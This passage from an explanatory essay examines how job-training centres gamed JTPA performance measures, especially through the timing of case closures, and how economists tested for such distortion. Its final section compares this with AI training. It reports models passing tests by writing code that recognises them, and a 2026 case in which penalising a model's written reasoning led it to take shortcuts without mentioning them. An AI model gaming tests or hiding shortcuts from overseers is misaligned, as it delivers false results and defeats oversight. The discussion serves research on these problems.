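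This solution needs a good estimate of how each person would have done without treatment. Even an estimate that is right on average for people of a given type is not enough if the hospital knows more about individual patients than the regulator does, because the hospital can then pick patients who will do better than the estimate whether or not treatment helps them. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most twice the regulator's average error from not knowing what the hospital knows.

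They also simulated the problem with data on 7,264 stroke patients. When the regulator knew everything the hospital knew, paying for total gain produced an average benefit of 0.025 on a scale from −4 to 3. When the regulator knew nothing about individual patients, the same rule produced an average harm of 0.049, and when it knew only their age and sex, the harm rose to 0.064. Adding a few recorded traits to a formula like the JTPA's could therefore make the choice of clients worse.

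## What rewarding the measures did to them, and the comparison with AI

According to Goodhart's law, a measure gets worse once somebody pays people to raise it. The regressions can't show whether payment made the JTPA's measures worse or they were always poor, because states had already been paying centres based on their employment rates for several years when the experiment began.

The follow-up measures predicted gains no better than the older ones, even though they came in only in 1988 and centres had had little time to learn how to manipulate them. This hints that the measures were poor from the start, but a proper test of Goodhart's law has to compare the same measure before and after it was rewarded.

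### How centres chose the date

The best evidence of gaming concerns termination dates. Job training has no natural end, since a client may finish one course, start another, or come back for help with finding work. The JTPA therefore let centres decide when to close a case, up to 90 days after the last service. Since the employment rate depended on that date, a centre could pick the date that made its performance look best.

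If a client had a job when her course ended, the centre did best to close her case at once, because she might lose the job. If she had no job, it did best to wait and close the case on the day she found one. A woman who finished a course on 1 March, started work on 20 April and lost the job in May could still count as a success. The centre had to record a failure only if a client found no job within 90 days.

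*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that centres in the National JTPA Study did on average follow this strategy. The share of trainees with jobs was 47.0 percent on the last day of training and 58.3 percent on the termination dates that the centres chose. Without that choice, the centres would have reported an employment rate about a fifth lower.

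Not all of this 11.3-point difference is gaming. The Department of Labor allowed the 90 days partly so that centres could help people find work, and some of the jobs presumably came from that help. What centres did at the end of the programme year, in June, is harder to explain innocently. By then a centre usually had some clients who had finished training within the past 90 days and were still unemployed. It could terminate them now or carry them over into next year's figures. The largest number it could terminate and still meet its standard was

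n = E / S − N

where N is the number of people it had already terminated that year, E is how many of them had jobs, and S is the standard. Suppose a centre with a standard of 64 percent had terminated 180 people, 120 of them with jobs, and had 20 unemployed clients left over. The formula gives 7.5, so it should terminate seven and hold back 13. If 140 of the 180 had jobs, it could terminate all 20 and still pass. If only 110 had jobs, it had already failed, and it should also terminate all 20 so as to start the next year with a clean slate.

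Centres behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. They ended unemployed clients' enrolment sooner when the centre was far above or far below the standard, and later when it was close. A client's need for further help probably did not depend on how near her centre was to its target.

The wage measures led to similar behaviour. Centres tended to delay terminating employed clients who were likely to move to a better-paid job. Waiting was risky, because about a quarter of those with a job at termination no longer had the same job three months later.

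### Whether the gaming did harm

Picking convenient dates made the scores too high, which the department could make up for by raising the standards. Courty and Marschke found signs that it also harmed trainees. Centres that manipulated dates the most produced smaller earnings gains per trainee, perhaps because watching the caseload for the right moment took up staff time. However, badly run centres may both train people poorly and rely more on favourable dates, and the experiment covered only 16 centres.

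A second finding is less open to this objection because it compares different times of year. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, and people who were in training in June gained less from the programme. The people who train in June may differ from others, but the timing fits the view that staff turned from training to paperwork as the deadline approached. In *Measuring Government Performance* (2011), a review of gaming in many organisations, Courty and Marschke note that studies rarely measure the harm it does.

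### Comparing a measure before and after the reward

Goodhart's law holds only if the relation between score and impact weakens, and evidence of gaming alone doesn't show that it has. If every centre added 11 points to its employment rate by gaming, the best centres would still have the highest scores.

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, devised a way to test for this. Sloof and van Praag (2008), in *The Degradation of Distorted Performance Measures*, set out the underlying model, which for a single measure comes to

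score = (v + η)e + wg + noise

value = ve − ζg + noise

Here e is useful effort and g is effort spent on gaming. A unit of useful effort adds v to the programme's value, but the measure credits it with v + η, which may be too much or too little. A unit of gaming adds w to the score and takes ζ away from the value. If the reward is β per point of score, and the two kinds of effort cost the centre e²/2 and g²/2, the centre does best to choose

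e = β(v + η) and g = βw

When β is zero, nobody bothers to game the measure. (In the full model, other rewarded measures keep the centre working in the meantime.) Once β is positive, the centres with the easiest opportunities for gaming raise their scores the most, whether or not they train people well. An invented example with three centres shows what this can do:

| Centre | Score before | Gain before | Score after | Gain after |
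|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming is easy | 50 | $500 | 65 | $400 |
| Gaming is harder | 55 | $700 | 60 | $650 |
| Gaming is impossible | 60 | $900 | 60 | $900 |

The centre with the highest score has the largest gain before the reward and the smallest afterwards. An official who looked only at the scores would think that the reward had worked, because the average score has risen from 55 to almost 62, but the average gain has fallen from $700 to $650.

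The test is whether the correlation between score and value falls when the reward begins. If it does, the measure is distorted, either because centres are gaming it or because they are putting useful effort into the wrong activities, some of which count for too much in the measure. Unlike the correlation, the covariance does not shrink merely because scores become more spread out, so a fall in the covariance points to gaming in particular, as long as overall incentives have not weakened.

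Courty and Marschke applied the test to the follow-up measures, comparing their association with the programme's impact before and after the measures took effect. They found evidence consistent with distortion, which Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, call weak support.

Strong support would have been surprising, because estimates of the programme's impact are noisy. Splitting a sample into equal periods before and after the reward makes the standard error of each slope about 1.4 times that of the whole-sample slope, and the difference between the two slopes has a standard error twice that of the whole-sample slope. The regressions in the 2002 paper could hardly detect a relation between score and impact, so a change in that relation is even harder to detect.

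The association between a measure and the goal can also change for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as a recession. It can also weaken when an organisation adopts a measure because it tracked the goal well for a few years. Some of that fit is luck, and it would fade even if nobody responded to the reward. This is less of a problem for the JTPA, because the federal government introduced the measures and centres did not choose their own.

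Measures becoming less reliable once they are rewarded is a serious problem for company pay, which Sloof and van Praag studied. They examined Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after a charge for the capital a firm uses, which many American firms adopted for executive bonuses in the mid-1990s. To allow for luck and changes in the economy, they compared each adopter with a similar firm that had not adopted it. The measure's link with shareholders' returns weakened among adopters compared with the other firms, in a way that suggested gaming. They add that Economic Value Added may still be better than the alternatives, since executives can probably manipulate any measure a firm could realistically use.

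### How the government revised the measures

Gaming of this kind began before the JTPA. The previous federal programme, under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, tested similar measures in its last years and did not limit how long a centre could keep a case open. According to Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, the Department of Labor found that some participants stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with the programme. The Department responded with the 90-day limit, and centres then learned to game the measures within it.

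In 1990 the department phased out the measures taken at termination in favour of those taken 13 weeks later, partly because the GAO had found that centres were concentrating on quick job placement. The change also made the choice of termination date less useful, because some of the new measures covered the whole 13 weeks.

Centres adapted again. In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed the 16 centres from the experiment by telephone. Eleven answered the questions about follow-up, and nine of these had begun to monitor clients through the 13 weeks. One centre phoned clients in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and offered counselling and another placement to anyone out of work. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing. This help may well have kept some people in work for good, but the administrators said the help ended after week 13.

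The cost measure shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change to the standards is an improvement. Officials came to believe that the measure discouraged longer courses, and began to phase it out in 1990. In research summarised in the 2011 review, Marschke found that centres then offered more vocational classroom training, but that the programme's earnings gains fell because this was the least effective and most expensive of the main kinds of training. The cost measure had apparently been leading centres to choose more effective training. Firms that sold classroom training had lobbied against the measure, which may have contributed to its removal.

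The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which replaced the JTPA in 2000, extended the follow-up period to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also introduced a measure of how much trainees' earnings had risen since before the programme. This came closer to measuring impact, although Ashenfelter's dip would make even a useless programme look good. Barnow (2011) reports in *Lessons from the WIA Performance Measures* that by 2011 the standard earnings measure was again an average of earnings after the programme. The employment measure had improved in one respect, as it now left out people who already had a job when they entered.

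The new law dropped the formula that had lowered a centre's target when it served harder cases. Federal and state officials were to negotiate the targets instead, though some people involved complained that the department imposed them. Barnow argues that without the formula, the incentive for cream skimming should have been stronger than under the JTPA. In 2002 the GAO concluded that the need to meet targets might be "the driving factor" in local decisions about whom to serve.

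Congress replaced this law with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, which restored statistical adjustment. Its main employment and earnings measures use the second and fourth quarters after a person leaves the program. They cover a longer period than the JTPA's did, but they still record outcomes rather than the program's effect on them.

Courty and Marschke see this history as learning by trial and error. They acknowledge that other pressures may have played a part. Officials can also draw the wrong lesson, as the cost measure shows. Their account also casts doubt on the advice to find measures that predict lasting gains before attaching money to them, because a study done before a measure is rewarded cannot show how easily people will game it afterwards. They think the only way to find out is to reward the measure and watch what happens, which is slow and expensive. They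 suggest measuring employment on a random date within a long window, so that centres can't prepare for a particular day, much as tax authorities choose at random whom to audit.

### The comparison with AI training

The JTPA studies are about caseworkers and trainees, so any lesson for AI rests on analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt automatically, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is usually a proxy for what the developers want. For example, developers who want working software may reward a model for code that passes a set of automatic tests, but the model can also pass by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

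| JTPA | AI training |
|---|---|
| Training centre | Model |
| Employment rate or average wage | Reward signal, such as the share of tests passed |
| Budget award | Adjustment of the model towards high-scoring behaviour |
| Long-run gain in earnings | What the developers want, such as software that works |
| Choice of termination date | Code written to fit the tests |

AI researchers can run the before-and-after comparison under much better conditions. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using language models far smaller than those of 2026. They used one large scoring model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then used the smaller models' scores as the reward. As they optimised harder, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at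 first and then fell.

One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the true score followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Up to that point the proxy is useful, and beyond it further optimisation does harm. This is a cleaner demonstration of Goodhart's law than the JTPA data could provide, although the "true" score was itself only a stand-in for what people want.

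A case from 2026 resembles that of the centres that kept unsuccessful trainees on their books. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning could therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

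A training centre also differs from a model in how strongly rewards shape its behaviour. Caseworkers had their own aims, such as the wish of those in Corpus Christi to help the worst-off applicants, and the reward affected them only weakly because their salaries did not depend on their scores. Reinforcement learning acts on the model directly, though habits from earlier training may limit its effect for a while. The fairly mild distortions in the JTPA are therefore no reason to expect mild ones in AI.

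AI training also involves more optimisation than the JTPA did. A centre received one set of scores a year, and its staff had to work out from experience which tricks raised them. An AI training run may score millions of attempts, so even a rare trick has a good chance of turning up, and the reward then makes it more common.

Cream skimming is a weaker parallel to AI, because centres chose their clients, whereas developers normally choose the tasks on which they train a model. It is the part of the JTPA story that people retell most often, but it is the least relevant to AI. The evidence for it is also mixed, and it had only a small effect on efficiency. The choice of termination dates is a closer parallel, because the centres changed the score without changing the clients.

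Developers can also run experiments faster than the Department of Labor could. The JTPA experiment took seven years and cost more than $21 million by one estimate. A developer can train two copies of a model, one with a given reward and one without, and compare them within weeks. But this helps only if the developer can check the real goal soon afterwards. A developer can quickly find out whether a program runs correctly, but has to wait, as the department did, to learn whether a pupil still understands algebra the next year or a patient stays healthy.
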